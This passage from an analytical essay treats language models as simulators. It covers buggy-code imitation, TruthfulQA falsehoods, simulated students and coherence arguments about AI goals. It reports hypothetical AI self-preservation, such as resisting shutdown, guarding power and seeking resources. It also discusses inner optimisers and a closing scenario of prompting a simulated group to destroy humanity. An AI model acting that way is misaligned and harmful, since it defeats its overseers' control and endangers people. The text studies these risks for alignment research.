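Codex wrote worse programs when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct programs than smaller ones when given the same buggy prompts.

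We would expect the basic result from the worked example, in which three correct answers lower the forecast probability of an error to 11 per cent and three errors raise it to 50, although the model and its knowledge are the same in both cases. The OpenAI researchers called the behaviour misalignment, which they defined as a model not doing what the user wants even though it can do it and can tell that the user wants it. They doubted whether one can speak of a model's "intent" at all, but thought Codex was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as trying to help. The buggy code does not help the user, but it may still be a good prediction of what a careless programmer would write next.

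The widening gap fits the account, since a small model that can't tell a subtle bug from correct code has no sign that the programmer is careless. But it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a small model that solves few problems after clean examples can't do much worse after buggy ones. The buggy prompts may also have been so unusual that they confused the model, though the researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

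*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much steeper fall when the potential bug was in the unfinished program that the model had to complete. Four code models solved between 41.1 and 54.9 per cent of problems at the first attempt when the opening lines were sound, and between 0.5 and 3.1 per cent when they contained a potential bug. The models did better with no opening lines (3.9 to 9.3 per cent) than with potentially buggy ones.

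The paper conjectures that the models miss small changes in code or fall back on common patterns. If the opening lines add a number that they should subtract, a model that misses the error will finish the program as if those lines were right, and the program will fail. In this explanation, the model doesn't infer anything about the programmer. The explanation fits the Codex result less easily, because those bugs were in separate, finished programs, and a model that missed them could still have solved the next problem.

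Models can also write bugs more often than their training data would justify. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examined coding slips that had passed testing and reached real software, and compared how often models wrote the faulty version and the repaired one. The models' training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall, yet they wrote the faulty version substantially more often. The bias was worst where the data contained only the bug. Some of the faulty code is therefore probably bad prediction, like the 5 per cent forecast in the chess example that underrated the player.

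### Common misconceptions on TruthfulQA

False beliefs raise the same issue as bugs, because a model of web text has to predict what people write when they are wrong about the world. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

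Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely in the training data. When GPT-3 gets a multiplication wrong, it has not learned its data well enough, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. But Lin and colleagues expected imitative falsehoods to become more common as models improved. Their results for GPT-3 were as follows.

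| Parameters | True answers | Informative answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

For comparison, 94 per cent of a human participant's answers were true, and 87 per cent were both true and informative.

Lin and colleagues found that larger models are less truthful, but they counted any answer that asserted nothing false as true, including "I have no comment". The smallest model's reply to the mirror question, "You smash a mirror", was true but useless. The share of true and informative answers hardly changed from 1.3 billion parameters upwards, but the share of informative and false answers grew steadily, rising from 58.5 to 79.4 per cent overall. The larger models gave popular misconceptions where the smaller ones had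 said nothing relevant.

The choice of questions also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers tried out a first batch on the largest version and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them. Several checks suggest that this selection does not explain the trend. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, variants of GPT-3 with different training data, were not used to choose the questions, and their share of true answers still fell from 43.6 per cent at the smallest size to 26.8 at the largest. Rewording the questions also made little difference to the results.

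The most convincing check changed one to three words of each question so that no misconception applied. The largest GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. Larger models did better on the altered questions. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produced the same trend as the main results, which used greedy decoding.

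### Which writer the model infers

If the false answers come from imitation, they should depend on whom the prompt describes. Lin and colleagues tried a prompt that introduces a Professor Smith, who has instructions to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers 58.1 per cent of the time after this prompt, but only 12.5 per cent of the time after a prompt with three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist. After the second prompt, when asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, the model replied that the government will harvest your organs and kill you.

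The improvement under the Professor Smith prompt came mostly from the character declining to answer more often. The share of informative answers fell from 97.6 to 63.3 per cent, while the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent.

The standard prompt contains six correct sample answers. By the reasoning in the worked example, the model should have inferred a reliable writer and avoided the myths, so it is unclear why it didn't. One possible explanation is that knowing where the 1992 Olympics took place is poor evidence that a writer rejects superstitions. Another is that the question is itself evidence, since bad luck is a likely topic after a question about smashing a mirror, whoever is writing.

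Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for this inside Alpaca, an early model with some training to follow instructions. They trained linear probes on its activations as it processed a TruthfulQA question, before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65 per cent, which is above chance but far from reliable. The probes did no better than guessing at the start of the prompt, where the wording was the same for every question.

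Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca further on true answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automated judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human raters. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated judge's figure to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Because the test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, the researchers conclude that the training changed what kind of writer the model imitates.

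That reading is reasonable, but the model may partly have learned to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with made-up arithmetic. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with its source. Every operation had a right and a wrong meaning, so one source might treat a symbol as addition and another as subtraction. In one data set, two of the four sources were reliable on all operations and the other two on none. In the other data set, each source was reliable on different operations.

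A probe was trained on half the operations and used to predict whether the model would answer correctly on the other half. Its predictions were more accurate when the same sources were reliable across all the operations. The worked example also assumes that a writer's reliability is the same across subjects, because it gives each writer a single error rate. If people who are wrong about medicine are no more likely to be wrong about law, an accurate model should not treat a writer's errors in one subject as evidence of errors in the other.

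### Later results on TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues added results for newer models that outside researchers had tested. The scores of three of these models declined with size but rose again at large sizes. One was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to people's preferences. Another was a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. Without that training, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had.

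*new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, published by TruthfulQA's creators in January 2025, reports that the highest-scoring models were now often the most capable ones, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, was probably close to human performance. It adds that truthfulness now seems to improve with size even among base models, although its writers are unsure whether this holds for the original test, in which models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability.

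The result for base models means that better prediction does not always bring more misconceptions. An accurate model should give a myth the probability it has after the particular text in the prompt. Many web pages mention a myth to correct it, and a better model may be better at recognising the start of such a page. Later training data may also contain the TruthfulQA questions, public since 2021, and their correct answers.

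### Simulated people who know too much

Users of Codex and GPT-3 wanted correct answers but got plausible human errors, while researchers who want such errors often get correct answers instead.

Milička and colleagues (2024) reported success in getting language models to simulate less capable characters. Their paper's title claims that the models can "downplay their cognitive abilities" to fit the persona they simulate. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls this wording a shortcut and proposes a less catchy version, that people can use models to simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. "Downplay" suggests a clever speaker who is holding back, whereas on the simulator view the limited character is the only speaker in the text.

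In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) took the approach that had worked for Maia and trained a model on records of what people did. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted participants' decisions in the test data well.

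Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* criticises them for inferring matching mental processes from matching behaviour. The objection is fair, but it barely weakens the claim that a predictor can depict people as they are, which requires only that it get their choices right. A more relevant limitation is that, as in chess, predicting a participant's next choice is easier than generating a whole session.

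Models do worse when they work only from a description. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes attempts to repeat well-known human experiments with simulated participants. The models reproduced results from economics, psycholinguistics and social psychology, but not from an experiment on the wisdom of crowds. In such experiments, many people estimate a quantity, and the average is often accurate even though individual guesses can be far off. The larger and more aligned models simulated participants whose answers were more accurate than any real crowd's would be. The paper calls this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

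A crowd of this kind would mislead anyone who used it to study human error. Log loss would penalise the model for producing it, just as it penalises a model for predicting better moves than a chess player actually makes.

### Simulated students

Developers now use simulated students to train teachers and test tutoring software, so they need characters who misunderstand things as learners do. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this requirement cognitive fidelity. A profile specifies what a pupil has mastered, what they misunderstand and how far they can reason, and the character should stay within these limits throughout a conversation with a teacher. The paper calls it competence leakage when the character displays knowledge that the profile rules out.

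Such failures seem to be common. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) reviews work in which models told to simulate students at particular proficiency levels still performed well on the tasks. In interviews, teachers who had tutored simulated students complained that the students all used complex language and showed little emotion. *StudentSim* (2026) adds that teachers found simulated students too attentive, and inconsistent from one turn to the next. It also cites comparisons with real students that found systematic differences in how many problems the two groups solve and what kinds of errors they make.

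The kinds of errors matter because it is easy to produce the right number of wrong answers. One could have a model answer correctly and then replace 40 per cent of the answers with random numbers, but those errors would have no pattern that reveals a belief. A real pupil who believes that a longer decimal is always larger will get some comparisons right and others wrong, and a teacher can work out the belief from which ones are wrong.

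Real novices also repeat their mistakes. *BEAGLE* (2026) measures how often the same type of error recurs within a run. Errors recurred in only 7.8 per cent of runs with an ordinary language model, which quickly found and corrected them. The rate was 86.2 per cent for the BEAGLE system, which is designed to enforce novice behaviour, and 92.0 per cent for an older program that follows fixed rules.

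The paper places BEAGLE's 86.2 per cent within a realistic range for novices, but it takes the ends of that range from the ordinary language model and the rule-based program. Without a rate for human novices on the same problems, 86.2 per cent could be about right or much too high. The ordinary model's much lower figure, 7.8 per cent, does show that its novices learned from their errors very quickly.

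Models simulate students better when they are given more information about real errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison between bugs from GPT-4 and bugs from students. GPT-4 could produce a plausible mix of bugs only after the researchers supplied descriptions of common errors and their usual frequencies. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* reviews another project, which had more success after it based each simulated student on records of earlier learning. These successes prove less than Maia's, since in the GPT-4 case the researchers had given the model much of what they wanted it to predict. They do suggest that models can often write the errors but lack a good estimate of which ones to write.

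### Whether post-training is to blame

Post-training usually rewards an assistant for correct and helpful answers, so it may lead a model to expect competence from the characters it simulates. The effect could resemble raising the expert's starting probability in the worked example from 50 to 99 per cent. After one error, the novice would then be only 9 per cent likely, and the forecast for another error would be 9 per cent instead of 46. Even after two errors, the novice would be only about as likely as the expert. A model that expected competence this strongly would let a simulated pupil make a mistake and then have the pupil recover, which is roughly what the ordinary model in the BEAGLE comparison did.

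The gap between chat models and base models on TruthfulQA is evidence that post-training changes the default character in this direction, but it doesn't establish that a chat model is worse at playing an ignorant person when asked to. The result on simulated crowds is more relevant, but the distortion appeared in models that were "larger and more aligned", and a larger model would know more of the right answers even without post-training. A clean test would be to give the same descriptions of people to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare both sets of errors with those of real people.

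*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the more basic problem is that models cannot "unknow" what they have learned. According to the paper, even when a prompt tells a model to act like a novice, knowledge that the novice lacks still shapes its reasoning. The paper therefore recommends treating student simulation as constrained generation, in which the designer specifies which concepts and strategies the student can use at each moment and which misconceptions structure the errors.

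This is plausible as an account of how chat assistants tend to behave, but it is too strong as a claim about predictors in general. Allie could play far better than players rated 1100, yet it still played at close to their level. Similarly, a teacher who can predict which wrong answer a pupil will give still knows the right one.

The training text may be a more serious obstacle. Chess websites record every blunder, but few children write down their reasoning about fractions. Adults write most of the child characters in books, and give them tidier sentences and more insight than real children have. A model that predicts such books perfectly will produce an adult's idea of a child. This could explain some of the complex language that teachers noticed, and it would affect base models as much as chat assistants. The sampling method may also contribute, since a low temperature makes a simulated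 crowd more uniform than a real one.

The studies therefore suggest that a predictor can depict weak judgement, and does so quite accurately after training on enough records of real people's choices. But a particular chat assistant may still depict it badly if it has only a sentence of instructions.

### Capable characters who fail

A character can also fail without making any mistake. In chess, the rules and the opponent determine what follows a move, but in a story the model writes the consequences as well as the decisions. It determines whether the guard wakes up and whether the letter arrives in time, and the most likely outcome depends on the kind of story.

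A skilled thief might make a sound plan 95 per cent of the time, and a clumsy thief 50 per cent of the time. In a realistic crime report, sound plans might succeed 80 per cent of the time and poor ones 10 per cent. The skilled thief would then fail in 23.5 per cent of cases and the clumsy thief in 55 per cent. If the report was equally likely to be about either thief, a failure raises the probability that the thief is clumsy from 50 to 70 per cent.

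If the same thieves appear in a moral tale for children, where sound plans succeed 5 per cent of the time and poor ones 1 per cent, the skilled thief fails in 95.2 per cent of cases and the clumsy one in 97 per cent. A failure therefore leaves the probability that the thief is clumsy at 50 per cent, and the arrest at the end is almost no evidence about the thief's ability. It would be just as wrong to infer skill when a fool in a folk tale blunders his way to a fortune.

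Stories often blur the line between bad luck and bad judgement. janus gives the example of an ambitious villain who falls because of an oversight caused by hubris. The mistake is the villain's own, but it is easier to predict from the plot than from the villain's record of careful planning. A reader who counted errors would conclude that the villain was less capable than the story says.

One way to separate the causes is to judge each decision by what the character knew at the time, not by its outcome. Linda's request to David was sensible given what she knew, though it went badly. Another way is to keep the description of the character and change the genre. If the thief plans equally well in the crime report and the moral tale but succeeds only in the report, the failures come from the world that the model writes around the thief. Similarly, Dziwniel and Lu kept the chess positions and changed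 the clock in their experiment.

The same comparison helps when a model seems to favour one outcome in a story. A user might keep rescuing the villain of a moral tale, for example, while the model keeps finding new ways to defeat him. A model that accurately predicts moral tales will do this because their authors do, even though finding a new route around each obstacle is normally a sign that a system is pursuing an outcome. If the villain gets away once the user presents the text as a newspaper report of an unsolved robbery, the model was following the conventions of the tale. If he is defeated in every genre, and more often than villains are in comparable human writing, the model has a bias that accurate prediction cannot explain.

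## The robot that always twitches, and whether any behaviour maximises some utility

If a model defeated its villains in every genre, one could write down a utility function that ranks their defeat highest, but one could find a fitting utility function for any behaviour, even a stone's. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to argue that we cannot infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it has goals. One of his examples is a robot that always twitches.

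### How to make any behaviour optimal

Shah's robot has a fixed response to every history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot gave its fixed response at every point, and 0 to all others. The robot is certain to get 1 by twitching, and no behaviour can get more, so it maximises expected utility. The same construction works for an agent that always takes the option labelled "A", or for a chess player who gives away a piece in every game.

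Shah's own version awards one point for each step at which the action matches. That works if the robot runs forever, as he assumed, but it can fail if the robot can break. Suppose the robot's twitching makes it fall off a table at the tenth step, ending its run with 10 points. If it had kept still at that step and then twitched as usual for 90 more, it would have collected 99 points, so falling off the table would not be optimal. Scoring the history as a whole removes the problem.

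Shah was responding to the argument that we should not expect to find incoherence in a machine far more intelligent than we are, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. The twitching robot is also a maximiser, and it is harmless. A robot built to twitch as many times as possible might guard its power supply and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, but Shah's robot does neither. If it breaks down, then breaking down at that moment was part of a history with utility 1.

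Shah thinks people will probably build advanced AI systems with goals, so he does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. His reasons are how people build these systems and what they want from them, not a theorem.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes

The theorem behind the coherence argument is about preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out the theorem's four axioms.

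| Axiom | What it requires | One way to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to rank two jobs, even after a small pay rise in one of them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble is worse | Refusing any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A |
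| Independence | If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, whatever happens otherwise | Preferring A to B, but a coin toss between them to A |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to compress a description of the agent's preferences. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to compare, and gambles between them give infinitely many, but the theorem guarantees that ten numbers are enough to work out every comparison.

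Expected utility theory leaves open what counts as an outcome. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to have circular preferences, but if the outcomes are "a banana at time 1", "a carrot at time 2" and "an apple at time 3", it has bought three things that it wanted at three different times. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the everyday example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and who has not been exploited by the airline because they wanted to visit.

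If we describe outcomes finely enough, no choice ever comes up twice, so no observed behaviour can violate transitivity. If outcomes are states of the world at a single time, the axioms rule out much more. But the theorem doesn't imply that an agent cares only about such states, and many ordinary preferences, such as wanting to keep a promise, concern how a situation came about.

### A simulator as a forecaster

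A sequence simulator does two things that we could try to describe as maximising. It reports probabilities, and the sampling loop then picks words.

An accurate predictor's reported probabilities maximise its expected log score, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. This description is much more informative than the one for the twitching robot, because anybody who knows how often each word follows a given passage can use it to work out what the predictor will report.

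But almost all the information comes from the word "accurate". An expected score depends on somebody's probabilities, and if we use the model's own, any forecast is optimal. A model that gives 90 per cent to a move that players make 20 per cent of the time therefore maximises its expected score, by its own probabilities, as well as a perfect predictor does. Bales points out that a theory of this kind has two free variables, the utilities and the probabilities, and we have to constrain both before it predicts anything.

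### A simulator as a chooser of words

Suppose the sampling loop writes "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. If the two words have utilities u(yes) and u(no), the expected utility of choosing this way is

0.6 · u(yes) + 0.4 · u(no)

This average is lower than the larger of the two utilities unless they are equal. If "yes" were even slightly better, a maximiser would write it every time. The sampler can therefore be a maximiser only if it is indifferent between the two words.

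Language models normally give every token in their vocabulary some probability above zero, so the indifference has to cover all of them. At the last token of a text, every possible ending must be equally good. The same must then be true of every option for the token before it, and so on back to the first token. The utility function must therefore give every text the same value, whether Linda gets the job, David gets it, or the story turns into random letters.

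A constant utility function also fits every other way of writing, from a program that writes "yes" 90 per cent of the time to one that prints "the" for ever, so we can't use it to predict what the sampler will do. Many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling. The function then needs to be indifferent only among the tokens that remain, but we still can't use it to predict how often each will appear.

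Maximisers sometimes choose at random too. In game theory, a poker player who bluffs at the ideal rate is indifferent between bluffing and folding with the hands they sometimes bluff. That rate comes from what the opponent could do in response, whereas a simulator's rates come from the people whose writing it predicts.

We can avoid the indifference in two ways, but we learn nothing more about the simulator from either. We could count the computer's random numbers as part of the history. The sampler's choices are then fixed and Shah's construction applies, but the resulting utility function is just a copy of the program. Or we could suppose that the sampler values the mixture itself and prefers a 60:40 chance to either word alone. This preference violates the independence axiom, so the sampler is no longer maximising expected utility. We can easily express the preference mathematically by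 adding the entropy of the choice to its expected utility, which makes the best probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each utility. But the utilities that reproduce a forecast are then the logarithms of its probabilities, so we have to know the forecast to write them down.

### Simple utility functions

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah that we should ask whether a utility function is a good description of a system, and not only whether one exists. On his account, a system has a goal if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. A program that predicts Shah's robot only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. One that treated the robot as a maximiser would have to model the world and the consequences of every possible movement, so it would be longer but no more accurate. With a strong chess program, however, it is usually much quicker to predict its move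 by asking which move wins than by working through its code by hand.

The criterion gives sensible answers about characters, since a reader who assumes that David wants the vice-president's post will predict his behaviour well. It also classifies the Maia chess networks correctly. Assuming that the network trained on players rated 1100 wants to win predicts its moves less well than assuming that it plays like them.

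The forecaster is a harder case, because someone who knew the training text but not the network might predict its output best by assuming that it maximises expected log score. By this standard, it would then have a goal. Fernandez expects most systems that are best described as maximisers to seek computing power and try to survive. That does not follow for the forecaster, because we can derive only a forecast for the next token from the assumption. A system that is well described as maximising utility can therefore still be harmless, depending on what the utility is about.

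Shah objects that the criterion partly measures how little we understand a system. Many people predict their laptop's behaviour best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but they have no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Fernandez answers that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that a system is more dangerous if it is best described as a more powerful optimiser.

One can also dismiss the twitching robot's utility function as untypical. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proved results about far-sighted agents whose reward for each state of the world is drawn at random. For most draws, the best policy tends to keep many later states within reach, which for a machine could mean gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. But the result depends on drawing rewards for states. If we instead draw a utility at random for each complete sequence of actions, no action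 has an advantage over another. In any case, training does not choose a predictor's aims at random.

A more practical reply appeals to training. If developers grade a system by the results of a long task, a system that wanders in circles will get poor grades, and training will remove whatever makes it wander. That is a good reason to expect a system trained this way to act as if it ranks outcomes consistently. This conclusion depends on how developers grade the system, which is the sort of premise Shah says the argument needs. It doesn't apply to a base model, because its training grades each forecast without regard to what the forecast leads to.

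### Grace's pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour can be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. She says we want to know which behaviour is likely, and an argument can change probabilities without ruling anything out. She also says coherence concerns whether a system's behaviour fits what it actually prefers, so a system may be acting against its own preferences even though an observer can always find a utility function that its behaviour maximises.

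She gives the example of an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function favours exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, and so do its users.

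Two parked cars illustrate the same point. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. From outside, both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off, once the couple settle their argument.

Grace expects a system that removes conflicts among its preferences to end up with preferences close to its original ones. A system that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up valuing a particular sequence of twitches, or being indifferent between all outcomes. She thinks greater coherence will on average make systems better at pursuing goals, because conflicting aims waste effort.

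She describes three ways the pressure could act. The agent may reform itself, but a base model that only predicts text has no procedure for examining and revising its preferences. The agent's makers may reform it, but in prediction training they select for low log loss, which improves inconsistent forecasts without making the characters more sensible. Coherent agents may also do better in competition, which might persuade companies to build something other than a simulator but does not change what an accurate simulator does.

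The sampler's indifference is also less strange in this light. Grace thinks an agent with conflicting preferences is unlikely to resolve them by becoming indifferent to everything, but the sampler never had preferences between words. She allows that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to something without preferences. She also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and humans are still incoherent after a few hundred thousand years.

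### Ngo's answer, and what remains of the disagreement

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Grace's argument needs an account of what a preference is inside a real system, and that she does not have one. She suggests in a footnote that an internal feature may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But this defines preferences by behaviour, which brings back Shah's problem.

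Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when the points run out. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximise its health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Ngo thinks talk of utility functions likewise hides how little we understand about goals in actual minds.

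Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant in the discussion, replied that even without a definition of damage, it would be a great advance to have a theorem showing that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points. Ngo agreed that such a theorem could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but not work out how to build an organ.

Ngo's objection seems right about what we currently know, but it does not refute the example of the cars. Two systems that behave alike can differ internally in ways that affect what they do next. We lack a method for finding such differences in a neural network and recognising them as conflicts between preferences. Mistakes are especially easy to make with a simulator, which has to represent its characters' incompatible wishes without being in conflict itself.

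Shah and Grace largely agreed in the end. Both accept that pressure towards coherence may turn an agent with weak and inconsistent goals into one with stronger goals. Shah claims that this pressure cannot give a goal to a system that has none. Grace thinks the pressure is probably absent in such a system, and neither knows how quickly it grows once a system has some goals.

### Avoiding sure losses without maximising

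Even an agent that has goals and never accepts a sure loss may not be an expected-utility maximiser. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent refuses any gamble that carries a risk of some outcome C. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent, 1 per cent or even 0.001 per cent chance of C. This may be foolish, but each penny buys the agent a lower risk of C, so the loss is not certain.

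Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that a money pump can establish completeness for AI systems. Suppose Linda has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and can't rank them, even if the Lisbon salary is cut by £1,000. She might swap the full Lisbon offer for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for the reduced Lisbon offer, which is worse than what she started with. But she can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up.

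With that rule Linda avoids the loss, although no utility function over the three jobs fits her preferences. It would have to give Oslo the same utility as both versions of the Lisbon job, and those are not equally good. A utility function over whole histories would fit her choices, as it would anyone's. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if we only want to model how a system behaves, not how it decides, but he does not argue the point in detail.

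Bales also doubts that capable systems will become immune to money pumps. Many company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even if no director has them, yet these companies survive in competitive markets. He calls this example suggestive, not decisive. Full immunity would take computation and effort that could go into something more useful. It would also give limited protection, since a swindler can cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it. Bales concludes that competition and development will push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they often meet.

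Whether a system that maximises utility is dangerous depends on the utility function. A function that adds a point for every chess game won, at any time or place and without limit, would give a system reasons to survive and acquire resources. A log score could do the same if the system maximised its total score over its lifetime, since it might then try to arrange for more predictions, and easier ones. A system that maximises only its score on the current forecast has no reason to do this.

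### Preferences over actions

A later LessWrong post by a user named deep proposes applying Shah's construction to useful systems. The twitching robot is useless, but the same kind of utility function can describe a useful program. For example, suppose one trading program maximises only profit. A second program could get a utility of 1 for doing whatever the first would do when that is legal, and 1 for making no trade when the first would break the law. The second program satisfies the axioms and earns almost as much, but its preferences are over actions rather than states of the world.

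The post argues that people who want useful AI therefore don't have to build systems that try to control the world. A developer could train the unrestricted program and then train another to imitate it within limits, at very roughly twice the cost. The author admits that this offers no protection if the original is dangerous enough to do harm before anyone can copy it. It may also be hard to judge whether an action follows a rule such as "do not deceive us".

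The proposal answers the claim that a capable system must, mathematically, care about outcomes. It gives less assurance of safety, because a faithful copy of an agent that pursues outcomes will do much of what the original does. If the trader corners a market by legal means, so will its imitator. Without the legal restriction, the imitator is close to a simulator with one character, and the harm it does depends mostly on whom it imitates.

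### Why a predictor's utility is broad, dense and shallow

In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer porby explains what is unusual about the preferences one could ascribe to a predictor. The post compares prediction with the usual kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system may take thousands of steps before it receives any reward. Such a system has to learn actions that are useful only for what comes later. porby calls the tendency to take such actions instrumentality.

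Prediction training grades every output as soon as the model gives it. A utility function describing the result would specify what the model should output in every context, and giving that output would satisfy it completely. Taking intermediate steps or changing anything in the world would not help. porby adds that such a model has "no greater coherence" to move towards, because it has no conflict that further refinement could remove.

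That is why Grace's argument doesn't apply to the predictor, and why the expected log score can describe a system well without suggesting that the system will defend itself. The same is true of the twitching robot's utility function, but somebody made up that function afterwards to fit what the robot did, whereas the log score was used to train the predictor.

A network might still learn to want good predictions, not just make them. According to porby's *FAQ* (2023) on the subject, such a network would make a worse forecast now to get better ones later. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely next words, and that texts are easier to predict after "yes". A forecast of 50 per cent for each has an expected loss of 0.69 nats. A model that raises "yes" to 90 per cent to get an easier continuation has an expected loss of 1.20. Its later predictions get no easier, because the rest of the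 training text stays the same whatever it forecasts. Training therefore discourages the habit as soon as it appears.

The argument is strong for text like the training data, where training scored the model's prediction of every word, but weaker for unfamiliar text, where its predictions were never tested. porby expects the model to produce mostly nonsense on unfamiliar text rather than competently pursue a hidden aim, but presents this as a prediction that needs experiments. An inner optimiser that predicts well because doing so serves its own goal is possible in principle, though porby thinks training is unlikely to produce one.

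### Goal agnosticism

porby's name for the property is goal agnosticism, and the *FAQ* defines it by two conditions. The system must have no unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world, so that the simplest good description of it as a coherent agent mentions only which outputs suit which inputs. And if we sample its behaviour at random, the chance of getting a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction must be negligible. By negligible porby means something like the chance of guessing a passage of text from its cryptographic fingerprint, and not 0.1 per cent.

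Shah's construction might seem to make the first condition empty, since a function from inputs to outputs can describe any agent. porby replies that this gets the condition backwards, because the test is whether we *cannot* describe the system as wanting something in the world regardless of its input. That still depends on which descriptions we count as good, so the definition relies on a standard of simplicity much like Fernandez's.

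The breadth of the training data makes the condition plausible for language models. A model that predicts a single chess player could well share that player's preference for winning. But suppose the model is also trained on antichess, a variant in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. If the antichess player's aims affect the forecasts for an ordinary game, the loss goes up and training corrects the forecasts. The model therefore has to make each aim depend on which game it is predicting. Millions of writers want different things, so there is hardly any preference that all of them share. By the same reasoning, porby accepts that a perfect predictor of one particular human would not be goal agnostic.

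Two imaginary machines show why the definition needs its second condition. InertBot does nothing, while DevilBot tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. A switch runs InertBot when it points left and DevilBot when it points right. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences about the world, because what it pursues depends on the switch. But nobody would call it safe, and once DevilBot is running, it probably won't let anyone switch back.

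In a language model, the prompt acts as the switch. As an illustration, porby suggests imagining a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which gives DevilBot. A randomly chosen position would almost never be dangerous, whereas a machine built to maximise some badly chosen quantity would be dangerous as soon as it started.

### Prompting a dangerous character

People do not choose prompts at random, however. A random string of tokens will hardly ever specify a player rated 2500 for the chess model Allie to imitate, but a user can enter that rating. A commenter on porby's account of implied utilities made the same objection. A model that can imitate a conversation between people might imitate ten clever people who plan together at a thousand times human speed. Someone could give them internet access and begin the prompt by stating that they want to destroy humanity.

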